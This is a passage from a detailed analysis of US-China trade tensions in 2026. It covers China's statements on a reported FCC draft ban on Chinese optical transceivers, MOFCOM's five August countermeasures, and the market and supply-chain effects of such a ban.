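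The embassy rejected the security case with the word "smearing", but in the parts of its response that Reuters quoted, it did not discuss firmware, offer inspections or explain why Chinese modules were safe. Innolight had been a little more specific in June about the Pentagon's list. According to Guancha, the company said it was neither a military company nor part of China's program for sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, and that it would present facts to protect its interests. It did not respond to Reuters about the draft ban.

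The most important part of the embassy's statement is that it made China's response conditional on material harm, rather than on the FCC publishing the ban. The embassy did not say what counted as material or who would measure the harm. A draft does not stop any shipments, and even a published ban on new models might take months to reduce Chinese sales noticeably, since customers could keep buying the approved ones. Beijing could therefore retaliate on the day of publication, by arguing that the harm was already clear, or wait without appearing to back down. The embassy's phrase "any action" could also include measures unrelated to transceivers.

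Some English-language coverage left out this condition. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* says that China "will respond if necessary", and the article drops the word "all" from the quotation. In the embassy's sentence, "necessary" described the measures, and harm would trigger them.

### The version carried in China

Chinese readers saw a slightly different threshold. In Xinhua Daily's version, credited to China News Service, China promises to respond to any action that does 严重损害, or "serious harm", to its interests. Guancha printed the same sentence. Wallstreetcn's *U.S. Plans to Ban Imports of New Chinese Data Center Equipment* (2026) translated the Chinese report back into English, with "seriously harm Chinese interests" in place of "material harm".

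"Serious" sounds like a higher bar than "material", which in legal English means large enough to matter. Chinese trade law has a separate term for "material injury", 实质损害, which the Chinese reports did not use. Taken literally, the Chinese wording left Beijing slightly freer not to act.

This deserves little weight. China News Service was citing Reuters, so the Chinese wording may well be a journalist's translation of an English statement rather than the embassy's own text. 严重损害 is also a common phrase in Chinese diplomatic complaints. The promise of "all necessary measures" is unchanged.

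Guancha made larger changes around the quotation. It called the American security claims baseless while summarizing Reuters' report. It also ended with an older foreign ministry promise of "necessary measures" over discriminatory lists, which a hurried reader could have mistaken for a new response to the transceiver draft.

### The answers of 5 and 6 August

At the foreign ministry's briefing on 5 August, Reuters asked what specific measures China would take to protect its companies. The question covered the transceiver draft and reported US plans for tariffs and minimum prices on polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, named no measures and did not repeat the embassy's phrase "all necessary measures" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 5, 2026*, 2026). He accused Washington of overstretching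 national security, said that protectionism would not make the United States more competitive, and promised that China would "continue firmly protecting" its businesses.

The embassy then adopted Lin's answer. *US actions seriously impede normal economic, trade exchanges* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, presented the embassy's remarks of 6 August as an exclusive, but they match almost sentence for sentence the Chinese text of Lin's reply that Yicai had published the day before. Only the English translation differs. The remarks again dealt with transceivers and polysilicon together and contained no threat. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 6, 2026* (2026) does not mention transceivers.

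The statements of those nine days differ mainly in what would trigger a response and in how definite the response would be:

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Condition | What China would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July | Foreign ministry | Robots and inverters | None reported | Take "all measures necessary" |
| 30 July | MOFCOM | Robots and inverters | The US persists | "Resolutely take countermeasures" |
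| 4 August | Embassy | Draft transceiver ban | An action causes "material harm" | Take "all necessary measures" |
| 5 August | Foreign ministry | Draft transceiver ban, polysilicon | None | Continue protecting Chinese companies |
| 5 August | MOFCOM | US restrictions already announced | The US insists on new restrictions | Take "further countermeasures" |
| 6 August | Embassy | Draft transceiver ban, polysilicon | None | Continue protecting Chinese companies |

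The embassy's 4 August warning of "all necessary measures" was weaker than MOFCOM's warning of 30 July. MOFCOM used the verb 反制, which means to counter or hit back, so Reuters translated its promise as "resolutely retaliate". The embassy's "measures" could mean anything from a diplomatic protest to an export ban. The foreign ministry had already used almost the same words about robots and inverters on 29 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and MOFCOM had used them about drones in December.

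The difference makes sense, because on 30 July MOFCOM was demanding that the FCC withdraw restrictions it had already imposed, while the ban reported on 4 August was still a draft. A definite threat could have committed Beijing to retaliating against a measure that might never be adopted. The embassy also does not run export controls.

The embassy named no product, company or date, and it did not threaten to cut off rare earths or stop selling transceivers to the United States. Outside commentators did bring up rare earths. Cignal AI, for example, called China's export controls "a strong card" because some optical components depend on these materials.

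MOFCOM's statement of 5 August contained the week's firmest warning that could apply to transceivers, although it did not mention them. In it, MOFCOM explained the August package and listed its complaints against the FCC, which included actions on telecommunications services, submarine cables, robots and inverters. MOFCOM ended by promising "further countermeasures" if the United States insisted on introducing new restrictions. A published transceiver ban would meet that condition immediately, without Beijing having to show any harm.

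## 5 August 2026: the five countermeasures and what they answered

The package MOFCOM was explaining in that statement had five parts, all of which took effect the same day. MOFCOM issued four of them, two as announcements and two as orders signed by its minister, Wang Wentao. The National Certification and Accreditation Administration issued the fifth, so some lawyers and analysts count only four countermeasures. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese guide to the package, includes translations of the documents.

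| Measure | Instrument | Legal basis | Effect from 5 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone exports to the US | MOFCOM Announcement 34 | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations | Officials review each export strictly |
| Factory inspections | Decision of the certification administration | Rules on compulsory product certification | US-based bodies may not do follow-up inspections |
| Compliance Testing LLC | MOFCOM Order 3 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Nobody in China may deal with the company |
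| Six more US entities | MOFCOM Order 2 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Nobody in China may deal with them |
| Imported printers and copiers | MOFCOM Announcement 33 | Foreign Trade Law, Articles 41 and 42 | An investigation opens, but imports continue |

MOFCOM's spokesperson called all five measures countermeasures against the United States, but the ministry gave other reasons when it announced two of them. It cited national security and China's duty to prevent weapons proliferation for the drone controls, and preliminary information about a possible security problem for the printer investigation. Cory Combs, who heads supply-chain research at the consultancy Trivium, recalled on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing used to deny that its export controls were retaliation, even when they came days after an American move. He thinks officials have learned that the White House responds better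 to a plain message.

### Drones: a review for every export

In Announcement 34, MOFCOM tightened controls on exports to the United States of drones, key drone components and related technology already on China's dual-use control list. It added no products to the list. Officials must now review each of these exports strictly, and exporters can no longer use "license facilitation" for them. CISTEC takes that term to mean the general license, which a company with a sound internal compliance system can hold for up to three years.

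Suppose a Shenzhen company ships one batch of thermal cameras a month to an American maker of inspection drones, and the cameras' specifications put them on the control list. A general license could have covered all 36 batches over three years, but if each batch now needs its own license, the company will have to apply 36 times. MOFCOM can ask each time who will use the cameras and for what, and the American buyer cannot count on a delivery date until the license arrives. A company that never had a general license was already applying for each shipment, and will mainly notice tougher questions. The new rule does not affect simpler cameras that are not on the list.

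McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expects the rule to slow deliveries rather than cause immediate shortages, and stresses that it is not an export ban. Many American manufacturers still depend on China for motors, batteries, radios, sensors and cameras, and she thinks smaller ones could suffer most because they have few other suppliers. Combs gave propellers and batteries as examples of what the rule might cover, but it covers them only if they are on the control list.

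MOFCOM published no criteria for granting or refusing a license, so American drone makers face the same uncertainty as users of Chinese rare earths.

William Bratton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, pointed out in CNBC's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) that the recent American measures keep Chinese products out of US supply chains, and that China responded by restricting its own exports to the United States. Both governments are therefore pushing American drone makers away from Chinese parts. This helps the FCC's long-term aim but hurts American manufacturers that have not yet found other suppliers.

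### Follow-up inspections at American factories

In China, 106 types of products in 17 categories need a China Compulsory Certification (CCC) mark before companies can sell them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026). After certifying a product, a Chinese certification body has to keep inspecting the factory that makes it. If the factory was in the United States, the Chinese body could commission a US certification body to inspect it, but the certification administration has suspended that arrangement.

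American manufacturers can still sell certified goods in China. To have their factories inspected, they will need to hire auditors from outside the United States or rely on other designated bodies, according to Wu and Leung (2026) in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’*, an Associated Press report. CISTEC expects higher costs and possible shipping delays. CNBC described the measure as a ban on Chinese firms cooperating with American compliance and certification bodies, which is much too broad because the decision covers only follow-up inspections for the CCC mark.

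The measure resembles the FCC's April proposal on foreign testing laboratories but is much smaller in scale. China suspended a single service for factories that sell to China. The American proposal would disrupt most of the industry's testing, because Chinese laboratories test 75% of the devices the FCC authorizes, according to an FCC estimate cited by CISTEC.

A commentary in the Shenzhen government's trade bulletin suggests two motives. One is to raise certification costs for American brands, which fits the measure well. The other is to stop American inspectors from collecting data on inverters' firmware and supply chains, which makes little sense if the inspectors are visiting American factories.

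### Six listed entities, or seven

China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that China had put six American entities on its Countermeasures List, while CNBC reported seven. MOFCOM listed six in Order 2 for supporting US sanctions over forced labor in Xinjiang, and a seventh, Compliance Testing LLC, in Order 3 for supporting the FCC. China Daily left out Compliance Testing. McCarthy's CNN article, *China hits US with sanctions, drone export curbs ahead of Xi visit*, explains the split correctly. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *China announces ‘countermeasures’ after US trade sanctions* (2026), mistranslated Compliance Testing as "US compliance testing companies", which wrongly suggests that China blacklisted a whole industry. Combs had seen the same mistranslation elsewhere.

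MOFCOM based both orders on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, after the body that coordinates China's work against foreign sanctions approved them. The law lets the government refuse visas to those it lists and freeze their property in China, but in August MOFCOM used only the ban on dealings. According to CISTEC, China can also penalize foreign companies that ignore a listing, for example by excluding them from government contracts.

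Compliance Testing is in Mesa, Arizona. According to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026), the company had "assisted and supported" FCC measures that endanger China's sovereignty, security and development interests. MOFCOM did not say in the order what the company had done, so other businesses that test devices for FCC authorization cannot tell what would put them on the list.

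The company can no longer work for Chinese manufacturers. Combs is more worried about what could follow if both governments begin punishing firms that check compliance, because each country needs someone it trusts to verify products made in the other. He does not think Beijing is systematically targeting testing firms.

Of the six entities in Order 2, Applied DNA Sciences sells technology for tracing cotton, Altana Technologies runs a platform for checking supply chains, and Stratum Reservoir does geoscience research. The other three are the Responsible Business Alliance, Verite Group and Human Rights in China. In *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), the state-run Global Times tried to explain some of the choices. It said US authorities had chosen Altana to help implement the forced-labor law, and Applied DNA had used the law to promote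 its tracing technology. Its only complaint against Human Rights in China was that the group had long made allegations about China's record, which is not evidence that the group helped customs officers. In its *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), the group called its listing "a blatant act of retaliation" and an attempt to silence human rights advocates.

China had used this law cautiously. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) describes the law's targets as mostly defense companies with no civilian sales to China, along with human rights advocates. China added 39 parties in 2025, down from 113 in 2024. Human Rights in China resembles the earlier targets, but Altana and Applied DNA do not, because ordinary importers use services like theirs to meet American legal requirements.

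Order 2 may affect those importers most, because they need evidence to overcome the American presumption of forced labor. Combs says some of the listed organizations are essential for establishing the facts inside China, so their clients now need a backup plan. Chinese exporters could also lose, because American customs may keep out a shipment of cotton that nobody can trace, even when no forced labor was involved. The listings make the American law more expensive to comply with, without making it easier for Chinese goods to enter.

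An importer that drops a Chinese supplier because of foreign sanctions faces a different risk, which is that a Chinese court may order it to pay compensation. The law firm CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes a case that China's Supreme People's Court published in June. A Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver a cargo because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese consignor. The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the company to pay compensation under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, although the parties had agreed that Singaporean law would govern the contract.

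### The printer and copier investigation

The fifth measure is China's first national security investigation under its Foreign Trade Law. It covers imported office equipment that can print and copy and that runs "foreign system software". MOFCOM defines this as drivers and embedded software that foreign people or entities develop, test or maintain, according to Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026). The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) says the legal power dates from a 2004 revision of the law. MOFCOM had since opened almost every other kind of trade investigation the law allows.

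MOFCOM named no country or brand in the investigation, though it had objected to the same kind of neutral wording in the FCC's robot ban. Han Kun concludes that companies cannot tell from a machine's brand or the brand's owners whether the investigation covers it, and need to check who develops and maintains its software. Combs named HP and Xerox as possible targets, along with Japan's Canon, Ricoh, Kyocera and Konica, and CISTEC warned Japanese companies that they were not exempt. Japanese manufacturers may therefore be hurt by a dispute between Beijing and Washington.

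The security worry is plausible. Printers, like transceivers, run firmware inside networks that may carry sensitive data, and they often store documents, which transceivers do not. Han Kun notes that China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2025, before the truce, about leaks through printers. In July 2026 the ministry warned again, about foreign groups that bought used printers to recover secret files from their hard drives and other parts.

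MOFCOM's printer investigation will examine whether the devices leak data, how far China depends on imports, whether domestic manufacturers could meet demand, and how foreign governments' policies affect China's security. Under the last heading, MOFCOM could count the FCC's bans as evidence.

Interested parties had 30 days to comment on the opening of the case and its procedure. MOFCOM can send out questionnaires, hold hearings and inspect sites. It treats what companies submit, including trade secrets, as public unless it has agreed to keep it confidential. MOFCOM is supposed to finish the case within 12 months, by 5 August 2027, but can extend the period in special circumstances.

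The law does not specify what measures may follow. Han Kun says they could include import bans or licensing, extra tariffs or quotas, a ban on government purchases, or data security requirements. The consultancy Eurasia Group told CNBC that a restriction on the software would be comparable to the American one on Chinese software in connected vehicles, and that China could extend the procedure to other sectors. Combs expects less, because Beijing has usually opened trade investigations in response to a dispute and let them lapse once tensions eased. He acknowledges, however, that a national security case is more serious and has no precedent.

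On 6 August, China's cybersecurity review office began examining products that the American security company Palo Alto Networks sells in China. It cited the protection of critical information infrastructure, according to the next issue of the Shenzhen bulletin. This review was not part of the August package. Combs thought it was probably unrelated and compared it to China's 2023 review of the memory-chip maker Micron.

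### Did the package answer the transceiver draft?

MOFCOM was unusually specific about the US actions it was answering. It named FCC measures in seven areas, including drones, consumer routers and testing laboratories. It complained "in particular" that the Department of Homeland Security had extended its forced-labor list one day after the two governments' trade negotiators spoke by video. It did not mention optical transceivers or data centers.

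MOFCOM may have considered the transceiver ban even though it did not mention it. Its list of grievances went beyond finished bans to include testing laboratories and telecommunications operations, on which the FCC had advanced proposals in April. But the FCC had published those proposals, while the transceiver ban had only been described in a news report with anonymous sources. MOFCOM would have looked foolish if it had cited that report as a reason for sanctions and the FCC had then dropped the idea.

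The timing of MOFCOM's package suggests that it was not a response to the US draft. MOFCOM acted only a day after Reuters revealed the draft, which is the main reason to suspect a connection, but that left little time to prepare. Global Times' *China launches first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026) is time-stamped 4:46 p.m. on 5 August in Beijing, which is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer. Even if Reuters had published at the first minute of 4 August in Washington, Chinese officials would have had less than 29 hours to prepare the package.

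That is very little time to choose seven organizations, get the sanctions body's approval for two orders, draft a new kind of investigation and coordinate with a second agency. Chinese officials probably heard about the draft a little earlier, because Reuters had asked the embassy for comment, and Chinese manufacturers may have picked up rumors before that. But officials already had other reasons to act. On 30 July MOFCOM had threatened to retaliate over robots and inverters, and on 1 August, four days before the package, it promised "necessary measures" over the forced-labor listings. In June China had taken two weeks to answer the Pentagon's list, so a response in early August was likely even without the Reuters story.

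The contents of the five measures do not suggest a link either, since none of them restricts transceivers, their components or the materials in them. The closest parallel is the printer investigation, which also concerns firmware in foreign equipment, but that investigation could just as well be a reply to the FCC's bans on routers and robots.

Andrew Polk, Trivium's co-founder, suggested in a discussion with Combs on 10 August that the package might partly be a warning. He said that data-center components had become an important driver of Chinese exports and that Beijing could see more restrictions coming from the FCC. He wondered whether Beijing wanted to "nip this in the bud". Combs agreed that this "stands to reason", but neither claimed to have evidence for it.

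The package was almost certainly not a response to the transceiver draft. A weaker form of Polk's idea remains plausible, because China would punish past FCC measures partly to discourage new ones, and by the evening of 5 August the transceiver ban was the best-known possible future measure. MOFCOM could have written its closing threat against "new restrictive measures" with that ban in mind, or added it at the last minute, but it could equally have written the same sentence a week earlier.

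### "Restrained", with a threat attached

MOFCOM described its countermeasures as "restrained in general", and on the whole this was fair. China did not restrict rare earths, raise tariffs or end any of the suspensions it had granted under the truce. Polk argued that if Beijing had wanted to wreck the truce, it would have reimposed its export controls and blamed Washington. Combs noted that China could also have punished other companies that work publicly with the Responsible Business Alliance, but did not.

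A Beijing consultant, quoted by Reuters and cited by CISTEC, thought both governments were still choosing carefully targeted measures over sweeping ones. Wendy Cutler, the former trade official, was more struck by the number of tools China had used. OODA Loop's *China's retaliation against US shows depth of its trade war strategy* quotes her on the "breadth and depth" of China's means of retaliation, which she contrasts with its weaker response during Trump's first term. Both observations are correct, since China tried several kinds of pressure but applied only a little of each.

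The claim of restraint was also useful in bargaining, because it implied that China could do more. MOFCOM demanded that the United States revoke its measures at once, and said that it valued the "hard-won stability" of trade relations. It closed by threatening "further countermeasures" but did not say what they would be. Judging by the package, it could easily use its existing legal powers to extend case-by-case review to other dual-use items, put more testing companies on the Countermeasures List or investigate another kind of imported equipment.

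MOFCOM may also have named the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security in the hope that the White House would rein them in. Polk had heard that some American officials were looking for ways to press China without attracting the White House's attention, and that the FCC seemed obscure enough. He thought the White House might now give the agency clearer instructions. This theory explains MOFCOM's wording better than it explains the FCC's conduct, because the White House itself had a part in the drone and router bans.

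### Who felt it, and what remained in December

The package hardly affected the American economy as a whole. Polk called the drone controls and the printer investigation "pretty tame". He and Combs took the listings more seriously because a listing can end one firm's business in China without affecting its competitors, whereas a tariff affects every company in an industry. Polk believes that Beijing once hoped harmed companies would lobby the White House on its behalf but has since realized that this does not work. Eurasia Group thought Beijing aimed only to make US restrictions costlier to enforce while keeping the countermeasures easy to reverse before the September summit.

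The United States does not appear to have retaliated directly. On 13 August it announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and loosened its own export controls on commercial drones, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). Officials must have begun work on the tariffs before China issued Announcement 34, because Trump imposed them under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which requires the Commerce Department to investigate first. The two governments went ahead with Xi's visit despite the new tariffs.

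Peter Alexander of the Shanghai consultancy Z-Ben Advisors had told CNBC that both sides were collecting measures to trade away, and that most would be "ironed out" by the time Xi reached Washington. That does not seem to have happened to the August package. The two sides extended the truce at the summit, and China put the extension into effect on 9 November. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists what stayed suspended: some tariffs, special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on the Unreliable Entity List. All of these suspensions came from the original truce.

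On 24 November MOFCOM also extended a suspension of stricter export rules for gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite until 27 January 2027. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) does not mention drones. The case-by-case review of drone exports has no expiry date and was apparently still in force in early December. There was no sign that China had resumed the factory inspections or removed any of the seven organizations from the Countermeasures List.

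Conditions may even have become stricter for people connected with those organizations. Since 15 September, new rules have explicitly allowed Chinese immigration officials to refuse entry to foreigners who are on the list or otherwise subject to countermeasures. MOFCOM named no individuals in August, so it is unclear whether employees of the seven are affected. A commentary in the Shenzhen bulletin nevertheless advises Chinese companies to check whether a foreign visitor's employer is under countermeasures before the visitor travels.

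In early December, the printer investigation had eight months left, and MOFCOM does not appear to have published any findings. Foreign printers could still enter China normally. Unless MOFCOM closes the case early, it will still be open when the extended truce expires in January, and China can offer to drop it in the next round of talks.

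## August 2026: who would pay for a ban

After the August package, the embassy's warning about "material harm" was still China's only specific threat over the draft. A ban could cost Chinese companies a great deal of revenue and leave American data centers short of parts. Which harm would be greater depended on details the FCC had not made public.

### How share prices moved

On 4 August, after the Reuters story appeared, shares in Lumentum rose 7%, Coherent 11% and Applied Optoelectronics 18%, according to the version Aaj TV carried. Investors expected the three American transceiver makers to take over sales from Chinese companies.

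In Shenzhen the next morning, Innolight opened almost 14% down and Eoptolink, the second-largest Chinese maker, more than 10% down. Both recovered some of the loss by the close, when Innolight was down 7.27% at 947.74 yuan and Eoptolink was down 5.29% at 424.3 yuan, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Investors traded 67.5 billion yuan (about $10 billion) of Innolight shares, a record for the company. Both stocks lost most of Tuesday's gains on Wednesday but still closed higher than on Monday.

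Reports differ on how far Innolight's shares fell at their lowest point. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post for a fall of up to 16% and Bloomberg for 14%. Innolight is listed in both Shenzhen and Hong Kong, which may explain the difference. China's CSI300 telecommunications index lost 6% in early trading, and The Standard noted that an earlier sell-off had already shaken confidence in Chinese AI hardware stocks.

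*Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) gives the best-known figure for the damage, US$19.1 billion. This presumably refers to the fall in the companies' market value. Any such total depends heavily on the time of day, since Innolight's loss at the opening was nearly twice its loss at the close. The figure is also a poor guide to lost sales. The Chinese business site Huxiu blamed part of the panic on posts that described the draft as a policy already in force.

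Some Chinese shares rose, including Yunnan Germanium, which makes indium phosphide wafers for lasers and gained the daily limit. Huxiu attributed the gain to bets that Beijing would retaliate by restricting indium phosphide. But the stock had also gained the limit on the previous trading day, before the Reuters story, so those bets cannot be the whole explanation.

The companies said little. Innolight told investors that the FCC had issued no relevant document, and Eoptolink said it was monitoring the situation and could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Innolight added that it had plenty of orders and was delivering normally, Huxiu reported. Suzhou TFC, whose shares also fell, was assessing the impact and said it makes optical components and has no module business. A Yicai reporter who called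 Eoptolink's investor office repeatedly got through once, but the call ended immediately.

These answers were accurate, but they addressed only the draft's status and current orders. Investors were more worried about products the companies had not yet launched.

### Why the published shares differ

Most estimates of China's position in this market fall between 56% and 70%. Several measure different things.

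Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies supply nearly two thirds of the world's modules but earn about 60% of the revenue. If both figures are right, Chinese modules sell for roughly a fifth to a quarter less than foreign ones on average. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) forecasts the Chinese share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, not the share of sales or shipments. Martindale called the 56% "market share" in a headline, so readers who compared it with Counterpoint's figures could have concluded that the analysts disagreed.

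| Figure | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | Innolight's share of data-center transceiver revenue, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| 34% | Innolight's share of data-center optical component revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| 46% | Capacity share of Chinese makers that export to North America, 2026 | TrendForce |
| 56% | Capacity share of all Chinese makers, 2026 | TrendForce |
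| About 60% | Chinese companies' share of revenue | Counterpoint Research, Cignal AI |
| Nearly two thirds | Chinese companies' share of modules supplied | Counterpoint Research |
| 65–70% | Chinese companies' share of the 800G and 1.6T market | Huxiu |

The two estimates of Innolight's market share differ mainly because the company was growing quickly. Cignal AI put its share at 25% in the first quarter of 2025 and 34% a year later, and Counterpoint's figure of 27% for 2025 falls between the two. Cignal AI and Counterpoint also define the market differently. Counterpoint ranks Coherent second with 17%, while Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second with revenue of $1.1 billion in the quarter.

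The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily overstated how concentrated the supply is. Its *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) attributes two thirds of world supply to four Chinese manufacturers, but Counterpoint had named four companies only as examples. Two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, do dominate exports. Together with HG Genuine, a smaller Chinese company, they took 51% of data-center optical revenue in early 2026, according to Cignal AI.

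### What Chinese companies could lose

Innolight earns about 90% of its revenue outside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank cited by Reuters. Yicai's summary of the company's Hong Kong prospectus supports that figure, listing overseas revenue of 34.6 billion yuan out of 38.2 billion in 2025. Eoptolink's share was 96%. The think tank's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) puts the 2024 shares at 87% for Innolight and 78% for Eoptolink, so both had become more dependent on foreign customers.

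Revenue from outside China includes sales to countries other than the United States. Innolight earned 62% of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Standard. That is about $1.6 billion, based on Cignal AI's figure of $2.6 billion in total revenue for the quarter. This is probably the best rough measure of the quarterly revenue a ban could eventually put at risk at one company, and it is well below what the 90% figure suggests.

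Chinese customers could not easily make up the loss. According to Counterpoint, US export controls on advanced AI chips keep Chinese cloud companies building less dense clusters, which need slower 100G and 400G modules. Chinese makers therefore depend on buyers abroad for more than 90% of their revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules, which leaves them more exposed to a US ban.

A ban would hurt newer Chinese manufacturers as well as the largest exporters. TrendForce expects the newer companies to find it harder to enter foreign markets and to compete instead for domestic orders, which would worsen overcapacity and push down prices in China.

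### What American buyers could lose

Science and Technology Daily argued that a ban would "do little to contain China" and would mostly hurt the United States. This is in tension with the embassy's warning about harm to Chinese interests, but many Western analysts agreed that a ban would be costly for the United States.

Counterpoint says Coherent and Lumentum lack the clean rooms, automated packaging lines and high yields needed to absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. The Foundation for American Innovation also found that the two lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors. The think tank considers dependence on Chinese transceivers a strategic problem, so its finding is hard to dismiss as industry lobbying.

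Applied Optoelectronics, whose shares rose most on 4 August, sold $81 million of data-center optics in the first quarter, about one thirty-second of Innolight's total, according to Cignal AI. Coherent is much larger but does some of its manufacturing in China. Lumentum had left the module business and returned only recently, by acquiring Cloud Light.

Contract manufacturers are the other possible source. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) reports that American vendors were already giving more work to factories in Southeast Asia in May, when world shipments were on track to exceed 92 million modules in 2026. Cignal AI believes that Fabrinet, one of the largest contract manufacturers, would need years to replace the three main Chinese suppliers. Fabrinet would also have to invest heavily without knowing whether Washington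 would reverse the policy six months later.

Two American networking vendors told Fierce Network that moving production to the United States would take two to three years if rushed, and that building a complete domestic supply chain would take perhaps five to 10 years. One said customers expected to pay 5–7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected a premium of about 25%.

A large AI company could afford even the higher premium, which would add about $13 million to the $53 million module bill in the earlier example of a 10,000-GPU cluster. A shortage would be worse. Counterpoint warns that a missing batch of transceivers can leave "billion-dollar GPU allocations idle" and that restrictions could delay new clusters by several quarters.

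Demand for high-speed data-center optics already exceeded supply by about 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX*. Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro, interviewed for Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, therefore expected any disruption to raise prices for all buyers, not just the largest cloud companies. Smaller buyers might fare worst, because the largest companies could outbid them for the remaining supply.

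Yicai reports that Citi expected orders to move to Coherent, Lumentum and Fabrinet, and that JPMorgan valued the opportunity for US suppliers at around $10 billion. Cignal AI thought nobody would benefit in the short term. The banks may be right that US suppliers would gain, and Cignal AI that the gain would not come soon, since a supplier with no spare capacity can raise its prices immediately but cannot ship many more modules.

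Some of the warnings went too far. One vendor quoted by Fierce Network said a ban would "effectively halt" all data-center construction in the United States, and Science and Technology Daily quoted an analyst who said data centers would "literally grind to a halt". Those predictions might fit a sudden ban on every Chinese module, but the reported draft would bar only new models.

### How hard a ban on new models would bite

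Huxiu thought investors had overreacted. It considered the orders that Innolight and Eoptolink had booked for 2026 basically safe, because authorized models were still on sale. But Cignal AI expected a substantial effect. It thought the FCC would "certainly" treat revised modules as new, and the 1.6T generation still had many revisions to come.

An exception for older models would clearly not cover the next generation of modules. Cignal AI forecasts that 3.2T modules will enter production in 2028, with Innolight among the leading makers. Innolight has said that it is working on a 2.4T project for Google.

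A narrow definition of "new" would therefore cost Innolight little in 2027 and much more from 2028. American buyers would need about that long to find other suppliers, if the estimates from Counterpoint (12 to 24 months) and the vendors (two to three years) are realistic, so the ban would work as a gradual phase-out. If every cheaper or improved 800G module counted as new, the losses in China and the shortage in America would both come sooner.

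The definition of "Chinese" matters even more because Innolight has moved so much of its production abroad. In 2024 its capacity in China was about twice its capacity overseas. In 2025 it could make about 19.9 million modules a year overseas and 8.2 million in China, according to Yicai, so 71% of its capacity was outside the country. By the first quarter of 2026 its overseas capacity was about five times its Chinese capacity.

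Reports differ on where these factories are. Yicai, using the prospectus, lists three production bases in mainland China, one in Taiwan and one in Thailand that opened in 2022. Huxiu also describes a huge plant in Malaysia and a new one in Mexico, and Cignal AI mentions Indonesia. The prospectus is probably the best guide to what Innolight itself operated. Some of the other sites may belong to contractors or have opened later.

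A rule based on the place of final assembly would spare most of Innolight's capacity, and Cignal AI calls such a rule "straightforward to route around". Counterpoint thinks a rule based on ownership might push Chinese makers to restructure or form joint ventures. TrendForce warns that companies may also need non-Chinese parts, traceable origins, and independent firmware and testing.

Whether the ban would meet the embassy's condition thus depends on whether it defines Chinese devices by who owns the manufacturer or by where the devices are assembled. An ownership rule might eventually cost Innolight about three fifths of its revenue. An assembly rule might take some business from mainland workers and suppliers without seriously damaging the company.

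Co-packaged optics could complicate either rule. Huxiu reports that Nvidia announced on 4 August that its co-packaged products had entered volume production. It argues that optics built into a switch would no longer be a separate module for customs officers to identify. TrendForce, by contrast, thinks the FCC could refuse to authorize switches that contain Chinese optical parts. TrendForce's warning seems more realistic, because the FCC authorizes whole devices and can set conditions on their contents. Huxiu concedes that the technology is arriving too slowly to offset a ban soon.

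### The American and Japanese parts in a Chinese module

Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint. In 2025, Chinese companies had only 16% of the world's capacity to make the two most sought-after kinds of laser. TrendForce expects their share to reach 28% by 2028.

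This reliance gives American suppliers a stake in Chinese sales. If Innolight sold fewer modules, Broadcom and Marvell would sell fewer processors until other module makers could expand. Laser suppliers would probably find other buyers quickly, because lasers are scarce. Yicai reports that the supply of advanced lasers for 1.6T modules could fall 20–30% short of demand through 2027.

But more lasers would not solve the American buyers' problem. Cignal AI says the hardest part of the supply chain to expand is assembly and testing, where the Chinese companies are strongest. One vendor told Fierce Network that "most lasers come through China", which seems to conflict with TrendForce's 16%. The vendor may have meant that suppliers ship lasers to China for assembly, or may have counted cheaper kinds too.

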